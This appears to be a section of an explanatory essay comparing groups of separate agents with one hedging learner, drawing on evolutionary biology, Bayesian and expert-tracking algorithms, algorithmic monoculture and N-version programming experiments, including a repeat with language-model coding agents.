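Isolation is only one source of that variety. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* lists individual inertia and errors in communication as others. But Wu and O'Connor (2023), in *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, warn that the mechanisms that produce variety can do harm when they delay agreement on a theory that works.

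The simulation in *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning* (Ha and Jeong, 2023) produced variety without isolating the agents from each other. It placed 100 agents, all running the same neural network, on NK landscapes, where each agent could see the positions and scores of three others chosen at random. The network learned to copy the best of the three when that agent had a higher score, and otherwise to search at random. A random search seldom helps the agent that makes it, but it supplies new solutions for the others to copy. The agents scored 83 out of 100 on average, compared with 77.5 for the best of twelve standard rules.

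The group needed to hold many positions on the landscape at once. It didn't need separate parameters or barriers to communication, since all 100 copies had the same parameters and any copy could observe any other. Individual rewards mattered too, because training went much worse when Ha and Jeong rewarded each copy with the group's average score instead of its own.

### Different methods

The searchers described so far used similar methods and differed mainly in where they went or what they had seen. In 2004 the economists Lu Hong and Scott Page published a theorem about searchers whose methods differ. In their model, each searcher starts from a proposed answer and keeps improving it until stuck. Members of a team take turns, each starting where the last one stopped, and the team gets stuck only at an answer that no member can improve.

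Suppose the best solver gets stuck at two of a hundred wrong answers. Ten copies of it get stuck at the same two. Now suppose two weaker solvers each get stuck at ten wrong answers, with none in common. One can always continue where the other stops, so together they reach the right answer from any starting point.

Hong and Page compare a team of the best problem solvers in a large pool with a team drawn from the pool at random. They assume that no solver always finds the best answer alone, that for any other answer there is some solver in the pool who can improve it, and that a single type of solver is best on average. If the teams are large enough, and the pool is much larger still, the random team almost certainly does better. In a pool that large, the best solvers are all of the same type, whereas a large random team includes many types.

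The mathematician Abigail Thompson argued in 2014 that the theorem has little content beyond its assumptions. It assumes that every wrong answer can be improved by at least one type of solver, so it is not surprising that a team containing all types reaches the right one. She also argued that the random teams in Hong and Page's simulations succeeded because of their randomness rather than their diversity. The philosopher Daniel Singer replied in 2019 that diversity did explain their success, because members with different methods consider a wider range of solutions.

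Singer's reply is about what drives the simulations, so it leaves the first objection largely unanswered. The theorem assumes that someone can always improve a wrong answer, but it doesn't show that a real team meets this assumption. If all the available solvers share a blind spot, the team has it too.

The theorem also doesn't support isolating agents, because Hong and Page's solvers pass on every answer and all try to raise the same score. The solvers need different ways of searching, whereas Zollman's scientists need to avoid acting on the same misleading evidence at the same time.

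### Teams of AI models

In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) apply these arguments to artificial intelligence. They object that developers, benchmarks and forecasts focus on a single best model, and argue that groups of differing AI agents are more likely to produce deep intellectual breakthroughs. They claim that such groups have three benefits.

One argument for searching separately is called hypothesis breadth. Different agents explore different parts of a problem, and one can sometimes complete what another began. For example, James Watson and Francis Crick worked out the structure of DNA with the help of Rosalind Franklin's X-ray data.

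Another is sustained exploration, which they illustrate with stomach ulcers. An influential study in 1954 seemed to rule out bacteria as the cause, and most researchers turned to excess acid. A few kept working on bacteria, and in the 1980s they turned out to be right.

The remaining benefit is that separate agents can pursue competing aims in parallel. Careful researchers tend to stay close to established results, while bold ones are often wrong. It is hard for one person to be both careful and bold, but a community can include researchers of each kind. Singer and Garzino Demo suggest that some groups of AI agents could pursue unlikely ideas while others check them, with enough isolation that a cautious manager can't stop an idea before it develops.

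Many leading language models are mixture-of-experts models, in which a routing mechanism sends each piece of text to a few parts called experts. Singer and Garzino Demo don't count these experts as a diverse group, because they train together to reduce one measure of error and share part of the network. Singer and Garzino Demo therefore expect the experts to have the same blind spots. The experts also divide up the work instead of building on one another's ideas.

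Singer and Garzino Demo regard prompting a model to criticise its own answer as useful, but not as an independent check. The same training shapes both the answer and the criticism, so if the training data lacked some fact about a chemical reaction, the model is likely to miss the resulting error when it reviews its answer.

Elsewhere, Singer and Garzino Demo are less strict and accept that prompting one model to reason as an economist and then as a political theorist creates a useful diversity of perspective. But the model would lack the same fact about the chemical reaction in both roles. The two positions are consistent only if a change of perspective helps with some errors and not others. They also say that agents with different training data or architectures are much less likely to make the same mistakes. This needs to be measured for any particular set of models, and language models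 from different companies share many of their errors.

This case rests on history and models of human inquiry, not on trials that compare teams of AI agents with single models. It therefore shares the weaknesses of those models, including the narrow range in which Zollman's result holds. Another part of the case is that AI agents avoid the personal friction that makes diverse human groups hard to run. This is plausible, but the agents still use computing power that could have gone to a single model.

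### Fixed problems and changing ones

Most of these results concern a fixed problem. Wright's highest peak stays where it is, one of Zollman's two methods is always better, and Hong and Page's solvers look for a single right answer. The *E. coli* in the migration experiment kept adapting to the same conditions. In each case, variety helps the group until it finds the best answer, and then agreeing on that answer helps, which is why Zollman calls the useful kind of diversity transient.

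A group that has to survive later changes needs to keep some of that variety after it has found the best answer. If all the hikers gather on the 100-metre hill and a landslide reduces it to 60 metres, none of them is on the 80-metre hill, though they can still get there if someone has recorded the route. Separate search produces alternatives, but it does not by itself preserve them once the searchers compare results.

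As Fisher believed, a changing environment can also help populations reach higher peaks, a role Wright assigned to isolation. *Genetically integrated traits and rugged adaptive landscapes in digital organisms* describes computer programs that copy themselves and evolve. Losing a logical function called AND was usually an advantage in one environment but would have been harmful in another. Populations in the first environment could therefore pass through intermediate forms that selection would have removed in the second, and they reached a higher peak that populations in the second did not.

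A changing environment can also make separate populations differ more from each other. *Experimental evolution with E. coli in diverse resource environments* followed 42 populations for 2,000 generations under seven food regimes. Populations whose food supply fluctuated differed most in fitness from others under the same regime, and stayed different for longest.

Separate search starts slowly, so whether it is worthwhile depends on how often conditions change. In the migration experiment, the restricted populations were still behind at transfer 12. If conditions had changed then, isolation would have slowed these populations without getting them to the higher peak. Their greater genetic diversity might have helped them adapt to the new conditions, but the experiment did not include such a change, so it could not test this.

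## The case for one learner that hedges

One genotype can produce several kinds of offspring. Biologists call this bet-hedging when the genotype has fewer offspring on average but the number varies less between generations, so that it grows faster in the long run. If one genotype can replace several lineages, one learner that divides its bets may be able to replace several learners.

Suppose a plant comes in two types. In a wet year, type A doubles in number and type B shrinks to a fifth. In a dry year, the reverse happens. After five wet years and five dry ones, in any order, a pure lineage of either type ends at about 1% of its starting size (2^5 × 0.2^5 ≈ 0.01).

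Suppose one genotype produces half A and half B seeds every year, whatever the parent's type. In both wet and dry years, one type doubles in number and the other falls to a fifth, so the genotype grows by a factor of (2 + 0.2)/2, or 1.1. After ten years it is 1.1^10, or about 2.6, times its starting size.

A farmer can also keep both types by giving half a field to each pure lineage and never mixing them, but then each half ends at about 0.01 of its starting size, and so does the total. The gain comes from re-splitting, because most of the plants are A after a wet year, and re-splitting turns part of that growth into B before a dry year can destroy it. Separate lineages get this benefit only if they exchange members. *Global stability of an age-structured population model on several temporally variable patches* shows that exchange can even rescue a population that would die out in each of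 its habitats alone, provided its members move between the habitats in suitable proportions.

*An evolutionary advantage of cooperation* (Peters and Adamou, 2015) gives a general formula for how sharing affects growth. If a quantity grows at an average rate μ with random swings of size σ, its long-run growth rate is μ − σ²/2. If N such quantities with independent swings are pooled and split equally after each step, the rate rises to μ − σ²/(2N). With μ = 5% and σ = 40%, a quantity on its own shrinks by about 3% a year, while each member of a pair that shares grows by about 1%.

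Peters and Adamou's model assumes that nothing is lost in sharing. It also requires whichever partner did better that year to share its gains, even though that partner could raise its own expected size by leaving with them. A single genotype avoids this problem because splitting its seeds between types is part of how it reproduces, though a mutant that made only A seeds would outgrow it during a run of wet years.

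Expected size is a poor guide to a pure lineage's risk of extinction. If wet and dry years are equally likely, the lineage's expected size after ten years is 1.1^10, the same as the hedging genotype's. But 77% of that comes from 11 of the 1,024 possible sequences of years, those with at most one dry year. Lewontin and Cohen (1969), in *On Population Growth in a Randomly Varying Environment*, showed that a population's expected size can grow without limit while its extinction becomes almost certain.

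When wet and dry years are equally common, hedging does not lower average yearly growth. *Bet Hedging in Yeast by Heterogeneous, Age-Correlated Expression of a Stress Protectant* uses the term "bet hedging" only for cases in which the ordinary average of yearly growth falls and the geometric mean rises. (The geometric mean is the constant yearly factor that would lead to the same final size.) If six years in ten are wet, pure A has a higher ordinary average than the hedger, 1.28 against 1.1. But its geometric mean is only 0.80, so over many years it shrinks by about a fifth a year while the hedger grows by a tenth.

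### Seeds that wait and bacteria that switch

Many desert plants hedge by leaving some of their seeds in the ground. Cohen (1966), in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment*, worked out what fraction of an annual plant's seeds should germinate each year. *Internal cues for optimizing reproduction in a varying environment* sets out a simple version. A seed that germinates in a good year produces Y new seeds, a seed that germinates in a bad year produces none, and a dormant seed survives the year with probability V. If good years occur with probability p, the fraction that gives the fastest long-run growth is

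g = (pY − V)/(Y − V),

as long as this is positive. Suppose Y = 10, V = 0.9 and half the years are good. Then g is 0.45, and the number of seeds grows by a factor of 5 in good years and falls by about half in bad ones. That is a gain of 57% a year in the long run. A plant whose seeds all germinated would do better in every good year, but the first bad year would wipe it out.

Biologists disagree about how well they have documented bet-hedging in the wild. *Predicting evolutionarily stable strategies from functional responses of Sonoran Desert annuals* describes the plants' delayed germination as a clear demonstration of it, whereas *Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* (2020) says wild cases are still hard to identify. Strict tests require genetically identical organisms, environmental changes that the organisms could not have sensed in advance, and individuals whose descendants can switch back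 to the other form. These conditions are much easier to arrange in a laboratory.

The bacterium *E. coli* comes close to the ideal of a single lineage that hedges against change. According to *Environmental fluctuations and their effects on microbial communities, populations and individuals*, about one cell in a million in a fast-growing population is a persister, which doesn't grow but can survive antibiotics. A population descended from a single persister contains the same small proportion of persisters as before. Any surviving cell can recreate the mixture, so the bacteria don't need a separate strain to preserve persisters.

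Rainey, Beaumont and colleagues (2011), in *The evolutionary emergence of stochastic phenotype switching in bacteria*, describe an experiment, first published in 2009, in which bet-hedging evolved from scratch. The researchers moved twelve lines of *Pseudomonas fluorescens*, a bacterium that doesn't visibly switch between forms, back and forth between still and shaken broth. After three days in each broth, they grew colonies on a plate and started the next round from one that looked different from that round's founder, so a line continued only if it produced such a colony.

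For eight rounds, each new colony type came from a new mutation. In the ninth, two of the twelve lines produced bacteria that switched at random between opaque and translucent colonies, and a colony of either kind gave rise to both. The researchers traced the switching in one line to a single mutation, the last of nine. It also caused switching when they put it into the original strain, but it would have been at a disadvantage there. It could spread only because earlier mutations had left its immediate ancestor less fit.

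The experiment shows that selection can produce hedging within one lineage, although it did so in only two of the twelve lines. The rules were also unusually favourable, because discarding the common form rewarded novelty directly and restarting from one colony removed the usual disadvantage of producing badly adapted offspring. Rainey and colleagues argue that the human immune system exerts similar selection on *Haemophilus influenzae*, a cause of meningitis, because it attacks whichever form has become common. Simulations suggest that under this kind of attack, being different matters more than being well adapted.

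### Portfolios and bets

Investors face the same problem as the plant. In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz showed how an investor can trade average return against variance. The investor estimates each asset's average return, its variance and how it moves with the others, then finds the mix with the lowest variance for each level of average return. The variance formula given earlier is the case with equal weights and equal correlations. Long-run growth is roughly the average return minus half the variance, so lower variance helps even an investor who cares only about growth.

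In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, studied how to bet so as to maximise long-run growth. *Non-genetic variability* (2020) illustrates his idea with a series of two-horse races. If a bettor's horse wins with probability p and the bet pays even money, staking everything maximises the expected winnings after any number of races. But the first loss takes all the bettor's money, and with p = 0.6 the chance of having any left after ten races is 0.6%. Long-run growth is highest when the bettor stakes a fraction 2p − 1 of their money on each race. With p = 0.6 that is a fifth, and the money grows by about 2% a race in the long run.

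A bettor who stakes everything across many horses does best by betting on each in proportion to its probability of winning. *The Value of Information for Populations in Varying Environments* (2010) applies this to organisms and notes that the best proportions do not depend on the payoffs. The proportions of different types of offspring in a well-adapted population are therefore a kind of record of how often each environment occurs.

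That rule assumes that a losing bet loses everything. *Cell behavior in the face of uncertainty* (2023) points out that proportional betting may no longer be best when some of the badly matched type survive. In the example with wet and dry years, the best share of A is (2.2p − 0.2)/1.8, where p is now the probability of a wet year. This is 50% when wet and dry years are equally common and 62% when six years in ten are wet. If more than ten years in eleven are wet, the fastest-growing mix contains no B.

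This last result supports part of the case for separate agents. A hedger that aims only at growth will drop a rarely useful alternative if it can survive dry years without it. But dropping it is right by the hedger's own standard, and a separate lineage of B would also be dying out. Somebody who wants to keep B for another reason, such as a fear that the climate will change, has to accept slower growth, whoever looks after the B plants.

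*Adaptive Bet-Hedging Revisited* points out that Kelly's rule maximises growth over an infinite future, which no bettor or species has. The rule also requires the bettor to know the probabilities. In 1991 the information theorist Thomas Cover published a method that doesn't need them, the universal portfolio. The investor divides the money evenly among all possible fixed mixes of the assets and rebalances each mix to keep its proportions constant. With two assets, the total after T periods is always at least 1/(T + 1) of the total the best fixed mix would have reached. That fraction falls so slowly that the long-run growth rates are the same.

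Cover's method, which needs no weather forecast, would turn 1 unit into 1.17 over the five wet and five dry years. That is less than half the 2.6 from an even split, but more than a hundred times what either pure type leaves.

### Following a list of experts

Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire published in the 1990s, extends this to decisions of any kind. The learner has a list of N experts, where an expert is any rule that gives advice, and starts with equal weights on all of them. In each round it picks an expert at random in proportion to the weights and follows the advice. It then sees every expert's loss, a number between 0 and 1 that measures how badly the expert did, and multiplies each expert's weight by e^(−η × loss), where η controls how fast the learner reacts. It then rescales the weights to add up to 1.

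The learner's regret is its total expected loss minus the total loss of the expert that turned out best. With a suitable η, after T rounds,

regret ≤ √(T ln N / 2).

With 100 experts and 10,000 rounds, the regret is at most 152, or about 1.5% of the number of rounds. With 10,000 experts, the bound rises by only 41%, to 215. A learner that can see how each expert would have done can therefore consider many alternatives with little added regret. The bound holds for any sequence of losses, including one chosen by an opponent.

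But comparing the learner with the single best expert is too weak a test when conditions change. Suppose one expert is always right for the first 5,000 rounds and always wrong for the next 5,000, and another does the reverse. Each loses 5,000 rounds. The bound for two experts allows 59 more losses than the best expert, so a learner could lose 5,059 rounds and still satisfy it, even though switching experts once, after round 5,000, would have avoided every loss.

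*Switching between Hidden Markov Models using Fixed Share* (2010) describes a harder standard, which divides the rounds into segments and compares the learner with the best expert in each segment. Mark Herbster and Manfred Warmuth designed the fixed-share rule for this problem, and published their analysis in 1998. After the usual update has produced a weight v for an expert, the rule moves it to

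(1 − α)v + α/N,

the form used in *Mirror Descent Meets Fixed Share (and feels no regret)* (2012). Every expert gives up a small fraction α of its weight, and all N experts divide the proceeds equally. No weight can then fall below α/N. The rule resembles the plant that re-splits its seeds, because part of what the successful type has gained goes back to the others before conditions change.

Suppose a learner starts with equal weights on two experts, A and B, and updates by Bayes' rule, multiplying each expert's weight by the probability that expert gave to what happened. If the evidence favours A by two to one in every round, the odds on A after 20 rounds are 2^20, or about a million to one. If conditions then change and the evidence favours B by two to one, the odds halve each round, so B's weight takes another 20 rounds to match A's. After 1,000 rounds of success for A, it would take another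 1,000.

Suppose the learner never lets a weight fall below 1%. The odds on A then can't exceed 99 to 1, so B overtakes after 7 rounds, however long A has been ahead. Fixed share with the same minimum takes 6 rounds, because B receives its 1% on top of the weight it has left. While A is the better expert, a 1% weight on B lowers the probability the learner gives the actual outcome by only about half a per cent.

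When α = 0, fixed share reduces to plain Bayesian updating, according to *Universal Codes from Switching Strategies* (2013). With a well-chosen α and a fixed number of changes, regret grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds. But guaranteeing each of 50 experts a minimum weight of 1% takes up half the total weight, and with 100 experts there would be none left to allocate by performance.

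When conditions recur, the learner can give more of the shared weight to experts that did well in the past. *Improved Regret Bounds for Tracking Experts with Memory* (2021) proves a regret bound for such learners that, under mild assumptions, is better than fixed share's.

### One equation for beliefs and populations

Bayes' rule and natural selection follow the same arithmetic. Biologists describe selection with the replicator equation:

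new share = old share × fitness / average fitness.

If A and B each make up half of a field and a wet year multiplies them by 2 and 0.2, A's share rises to 2/2.2, or 91%. A Bayesian who thinks two hypotheses equally likely, then sees evidence that favours one by ten to one, also gives that hypothesis a probability of 91%. Share corresponds to probability, and fitness to likelihood. Cosma Shalizi pointed this out in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (2009), and Marc Harper did so independently in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic* (2009).

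Shalizi describes Bayesian updating as selection without variation, and fixed share adds the variation. Its weights change exactly as the shares of a population would if a fraction of each type's offspring mutated at random into the other types.

Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, found the same equation in a market. They simulated 100 traders who bet on a repeated event by Kelly's rule, each with a fixed belief about the event's probability. The market price was the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth, and each result moved money from the less accurate traders to the more accurate ones. After 15 rounds, in 10 of which the event happened, each belief's share of the wealth matched the probability a single Bayesian would have given it.

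Each of these traders has its own beliefs and money and gains or loses separately, yet the market makes the same forecasts as one program with 100 weights. The number of agents therefore can't explain how well the market predicts. Beygelzimer and colleagues also prove that the market's total loss exceeds the best trader's by at most ln(1/w), where w is that trader's initial share of the wealth. The loss in each round is ln(1/p), where p is the probability the forecast gave to what happened. For 100 traders who start with equal wealth, the bound is 4.6 for any number of rounds, and it also applies to the single program.

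The equivalence also counts against separate agents, because a trader whose forecasts are half as good as a rival's for 20 rounds ends up with a millionth of the rival's money, just like expert B. Keeping the traders separate does not preserve the losing trader's influence until conditions change. Cautious betting helps more. When the simulated traders bet only a fifth of what Kelly's rule recommends, wealth stayed more evenly spread, and the price followed recent results more closely than old ones.

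Selection is more general than Bayes' rule in one respect. *A probabilistic interpretation of replicator-mutator dynamics* (2017) notes that the fitness of a type can depend on how common it is, whereas the likelihood of a hypothesis doesn't depend on how many people believe it. For example, a fungus may attack whichever rice variety is most common. A single learner can still use weights in such cases, but it has to account for how its own choices change which alternative is best.

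### Isolated groups and one pooled system

Hedge and the market both use the results of every alternative in every round, but a learner often sees only the result of the option it chose. A clinic, for example, doesn't find out how its patients would have done on the other treatment, so a run of bad luck can make it stop testing a treatment too early. The same can happen to people who investigate in isolation. When a learner sees only the results of its own choices, one shared learner might do worse than several separate ones.

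In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine several objections to monoculture, in which one algorithm makes all the decisions of a certain type. Their main example is hiring. They reject the most common objection, that monoculture shuts more people out of work, because with a fixed number of jobs the same number of candidates go without one. They think the lack of exploration is perhaps the strongest objection.

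In the basic model, people arrive one at a time and choose between two options, each of which pays off with a fixed but unknown probability. Everyone sees the same few initial trials of each option. Everyone is greedy, meaning they choose whichever option has the better average in the results they can see and never experiment. Under monoculture, each person sees all earlier results. Under polyculture, people belong to k groups and see only the initial trials and their own group's earlier results. The test is whether an observer who sees all the results at the end could tell which option is better.

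In simulations with 1,000 choices, polyculture failed this test less often, and more groups meant fewer failures. Hedden and Raghavan also prove that polyculture is more likely to succeed if the process runs long enough. A greedy group eventually settles on one option for good. If at least one group settles on each option, the observer gets unlimited data about both and can tell which is better. The observer fails in the long run only if every group settles on the worse option.

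If one group does that 20% of the time, five groups with independent failures would all do it only 0.03% of the time. But the groups share their initial trials, which can mislead them all at once. If the trials raise each group's risk to 40% half the time and remove it the other half, all five fail 0.5% of the time, sixteen times as often. The theorem still holds, but part of its benefit depends on what the groups share.

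Even when the observer succeeds, some groups may keep choosing the worse option forever, because nobody in the model tells them what the observer has learned.

A single learner need not be greedy. Hedden and Raghavan mention the upper confidence bound algorithm, which ranks options by an optimistic estimate and so favours those it has tried least. They doubt that users would accept such an algorithm, since people don't want to buy a worse car to inform later buyers. But they note that large platforms such as Google and Netflix experiment, and that a little randomness or variety in people's tastes can supply enough exploration.

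They then consider hiring, where firms can't all choose the same candidate. In one set of simulations, firms chose among 1,000 candidates using imperfect estimates of their quality. Under monoculture, all firms shared one estimate of each candidate. Under polyculture, each firm had its own, and under ensemble monoculture, every firm used the average of all the separate estimates. Firms hired the best candidates under ensemble monoculture, slightly worse ones under polyculture, and worse ones still under ordinary monoculture. The ranking was the same whether firms hired in turn or all at once.

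Another set added learning over 200 rounds. In each round, every firm hired the candidate it thought best among those still available from a pool of 100, and all the firms then saw how every hire had performed. Under monoculture, all the firms began with the same five trial results for each candidate, while under polyculture each firm began with its own five. The ensemble began with the polyculture firms' combined results.

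Averaged over 1,000 runs, polyculture led to better hires than ordinary monoculture and left an outside observer better able to identify the best candidates. The ensemble led to considerably better hires than either and helped the observer about as much as polyculture did.

Comparing polyculture with ordinary monoculture is not quite fair, because the ten separate firms start with fifty results per candidate and the monoculture starts with five. Some of polyculture's advantage may come from having more information. The ensemble is the better comparison because it starts with the same information as the separate firms. Its results suggest that pooling beats separation when no information is lost in the pooling.

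Hedden and Raghavan did not test an ensemble in the two-option model. Pooling the initial trials would not help, because the groups already share them, and pooling the later results would recreate the monoculture that fails more often. A single system with one owner could match the groups by running k separate searches, keeping a separate record of each, and comparing the records at the end.

Hedden and Raghavan doubt that ensembles are practical. Building one from many hiring managers' judgements would mean asking every manager about every candidate, which could defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. Different firms may also collect different information, such as a personality test or a search of social media, and a central designer may not find each extra source worth adding. But they accept that real algorithms make related errors, which would reduce polyculture's advantage, and they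 argue that monoculture can do only modest harm overall when firms can choose whether to adopt a shared algorithm.

The simulations keep each candidate's chance of performing well the same in round 200 as in round 1, so they test whether a system can find the best option, but not whether it can recover when that option stops being the best. A greedy pooled system that had settled on one option would not detect an improvement in the other. A separate group that had settled on the other option would detect it, but others would benefit only if the group shared what it found.

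Minimum weights help less when the learner sees only the results of its own choices. If it tries B one round in a hundred, it will wait about a hundred rounds on average for its first evidence that B has improved. The 7-round recovery applies to a learner that sees B's performance every round.

### What hedging leaves exposed

A hedger can shift weight only among the alternatives on its list. *Score-based change point detection via tracking the best of infinitely many experts* (2024) notes that Herbster and Warmuth's algorithm covers only a finite number of experts. Its method allows infinitely many, but somebody still has to define the family they come from. Shalizi shows that when none of the listed experts is right, Bayesian updating concentrates, under certain conditions, on those closest to the truth. Even those may perform poorly after a change that nobody imagined.

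Averaging softens this when the experts are wrong in different ways. Suppose the true value is 11 and two experts predict 8 and 12. Their squared errors are 9 and 1, an average of 5, but the average prediction of 10 has a squared error of 1. The difference of 4 is the variance of the two predictions, so averaging would not have helped if both experts had predicted 8. Shalizi therefore sees a benefit in keeping several models that are mostly good but make different mistakes.

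Another weakness is that multiplying by favourable evidence cannot raise a weight that has reached zero. A computer can store a weight of one in a million, but a field of 10,000 plants with that share of B probably contains no B. Fixed share can restore a weight only if the expert still exists. A living population that has lost B needs a mutation, a migrant or a dormant seed to regain it.

One learner's alternatives also all depend on the same underlying system. Cells that hedge against an antibiotic share a genome, and a virus that exploits a gene common to them all may kill growing and dormant cells alike. The mathematics of Hedge assumes that an expert stays intact while its weight is low, and experiments are needed to test whether a trained neural network keeps its unused skills intact. Even intact experts may share a point of failure. A firm that runs ten forecasting models in one program,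 on data from one supplier, can shift weight between them when the market changes, but if the supplier sends false prices, all ten may become useless at once.

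## The view that independent failure matters more than the number of agents

The supplier's false prices would mislead all ten forecasting models even if ten firms ran one each. People who hold the third view conclude that the number of agents is the wrong measure of robustness. Ten agents that all miss the same problem are no safer from it than one agent would be. A single learner may be safer than the whole group if its alternatives fail at different times.

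Suppose five systems do the same job and each fails 10% of the time. If their failures are independent, all five fail together once in 100,000 occasions (0.1^5). If instead half of each system's failures come from a cause that hits all five at once, all five fail together at least 5% of the time. Joint failure is then at least 5,000 times as common, although each system still fails 10% of the time.

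Fifty systems would do no better than five, because the shared cause would still stop them all. That cause sets a floor on the rate of joint failure, much as correlation sets a floor in the variance formula. Improving the systems one by one may not help either. If engineers removed every failure unique to one system, each would fail half as often, but all five would still fail together 5% of the time. If they removed the shared cause instead, each system would improve by the same amount, and the chance of all five failing together would fall to about one in three million.

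A shared cause also makes agreement less informative. Gradient Institute's *Scaling Sameness* warns that when AI agents share a flaw, their joint failure looks like confirmation. Suppose a fifth of all machine parts are cracked, and an inspector misses 10% of cracks but never reports one that isn't there. A part that passes one inspection has a 2.4% chance of being cracked. After five independent inspections, the chance is about one in 400,000. But if half of each inspector's misses have a common cause, such as a crack on a side that nobody looks at, the chance after five inspections is still 1.2%, about half what it was after one.

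### Twenty-seven programs for one job

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program from one specification without consulting each other. The versions run side by side, and the system acts on the majority's output. If three versions each fail on one input in a thousand, and their failures are independent, two or more fail together on only about three inputs in a million. Engineers were using variants of this idea by the 1980s. The Airbus A310 had two separately written programs controlling its slats and flaps, and the system disconnected if they disagreed for too long.

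*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether separately written programs fail independently. Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 versions of a program that reads simulated radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. They were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each version had to pass its own set of 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million further inputs and compared the results with those of a reference program. A version failed on an input if it crashed or got any of its 241 outputs wrong.

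The programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst succeeded on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if they had failed independently. Eight programs failed together on two of the inputs.

Programs written at different universities still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 2,297 inputs and one Irvine program on 936. They failed together on 325 inputs, compared with about two expected if their failures had been independent.

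About half of the faults involved more than one program. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles. The two comparisons are equivalent in exact arithmetic, but with the computer's limited precision they gave different answers in borderline cases. Some programmers who had to check whether three points lie on a straight line allowed for an angle of 0 degrees or 180 degrees, but not both. Faults found in only one program were more often slips, such as typing the wrong variable name.

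Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone. Another possibility is that ordinary testing catches random slips but misses the misconceptions programmers share. If so, testing could make every program more reliable while making the remaining failures more alike.

The programs were short, at 327 to 1,004 lines, and most of the programmers had less than a year's experience outside their degrees. Knight and Leveson concluded only that voting may give less protection than it would if the programs failed independently, and they advised engineers to wait for more evidence before relying on it where lives are at stake. Supporters of N-version programming objected, and in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* the two researchers accused them of misdescribing the work.

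### Inputs that are hard for everyone

The students worked separately, but their failures were related. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) had already shown that teams with no contact can have related failures simply because some inputs are harder than others.

Imagine everyone who might have written the program, and let θ(x) be the fraction of them whose program would fail on input x. If we pick two programmers independently and at random, both of their programs fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaging over all inputs gives

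P(both fail) = E[θ²] = (E[θ])² + Var(θ),

where E means the average over inputs and Var the variance. The first term, (E[θ])², is what independence predicts. The variance is never negative, so joint failures are more common than that unless every input is equally hard.

Suppose 98% of inputs cause no program to fail, and each of the other 2% causes half of all programs to fail. The average program then fails on 1% of inputs. If failures were independent, two randomly chosen programs would fail together on 0.01% of inputs. They actually fail together on 0.02 × 0.5², or 0.5%, which is fifty times as often. This is because one program fails only on the hard inputs, where the other has a 50% chance of failing too.

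Joint failures can be very rare and still far more common than independence predicts. Eckhardt and Lee illustrate this with an invented population of programs, because nobody had measured a real one. On about 99% of inputs no program fails, and on each of the others at most a tenth of the programs fail. The average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If failures were independent, a majority vote among five programs would fail less than once in a billion inputs. In this population, a majority vote needs 17 programs to be that reliable.

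When most programmers would get an input wrong, voting makes a wrong answer more likely. If 60% of programs fail on an input, then among three programs chosen at random, a majority fails 65% of the time, and among five, 68%. With enough programs, the vote is almost certain to be wrong.

The same reasoning applies when one agent does the work and another checks it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, writes b(x) for the chance that the builder makes a mistake on task x and t(x) for the chance that the checker misses it. The chance that a mistake gets past both is then

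E[b] × E[t] + Cov(b, t).

The covariance, Cov(b, t), is positive if the builder and checker tend to have trouble with the same tasks and negative if they tend to have trouble with different ones.

Suppose half of a builder's tasks involve dates and half involve currencies. The builder gets 20% of the date tasks wrong and none of the currency tasks. If the checker also misses 20% of mistakes about dates and none about currencies, mistakes get past it on 2% of tasks, twice the 1% expected if the two failed independently. If the checker's weakness is currencies instead, no mistakes get through, which is better than with independent failures.

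Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to teams that use different development methods. They showed that diverse methods make simultaneous failures less likely. A single planner who correctly judges each method's weaknesses can therefore do better than agents who choose their methods independently, which favours the third view over the first.

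### Programs written by language models

N-version programming has mostly been confined to safety-critical systems because hiring several teams is expensive. Language models can write extra versions cheaply, so the method could become much more common if those versions fail differently.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with coding agents, which are language models that can use software tools to write and run code. The study used the original specification with five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed 200 tests. On a million inputs, 27 of these programs never failed, but two or more programs failed on the same input in 429 cases. If the programs had failed independently, about 115 such cases would be expected.

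This ratio of 3.7 understates how similar the failures were. One bad program failed on 10,469 inputs, more than half of all the failures, and chance overlaps with it account for most of the expected 115. An input also counts once whether two programs or a dozen fail on it. Twenty-one programs failed at least once, and in 121 of their 210 possible pairs, both programs failed on exactly the same inputs. Many of these 121 pairs spanned different programming languages or agent systems.

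Most of the failures came from two of the specification's fifteen conditions, which depend on whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. When the points are almost in a line, the first circle is far larger than the second, whose diameter is the distance between the two outer points.

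Other failures came from an ambiguity about how to measure angles, although Knight and Leveson had seen no ambiguity behind the common faults in their own experiment. Shape of Code's *reliability via n version programming* (2026) says that people often suggest a shared specification as a cause of common mistakes, but its author knew of no published studies that test this. Separate agents can't correct a specification that misleads all of them unless somebody has an independent account of what the program should do.

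When Ron and colleagues tested all 17,296 possible groups of three programs, voting still cut the average number of failures per million inputs from 387 for one program to 131 for a group. If the programs had failed independently at the same individual rates, the average would have been about 0.3. The worst program accounted for 218 of the original 387, so most of the improvement came from outvoting it. The worst groups failed on 419 inputs. Voting therefore gave good protection against a mistake made by one program but little against a mistake made by many.

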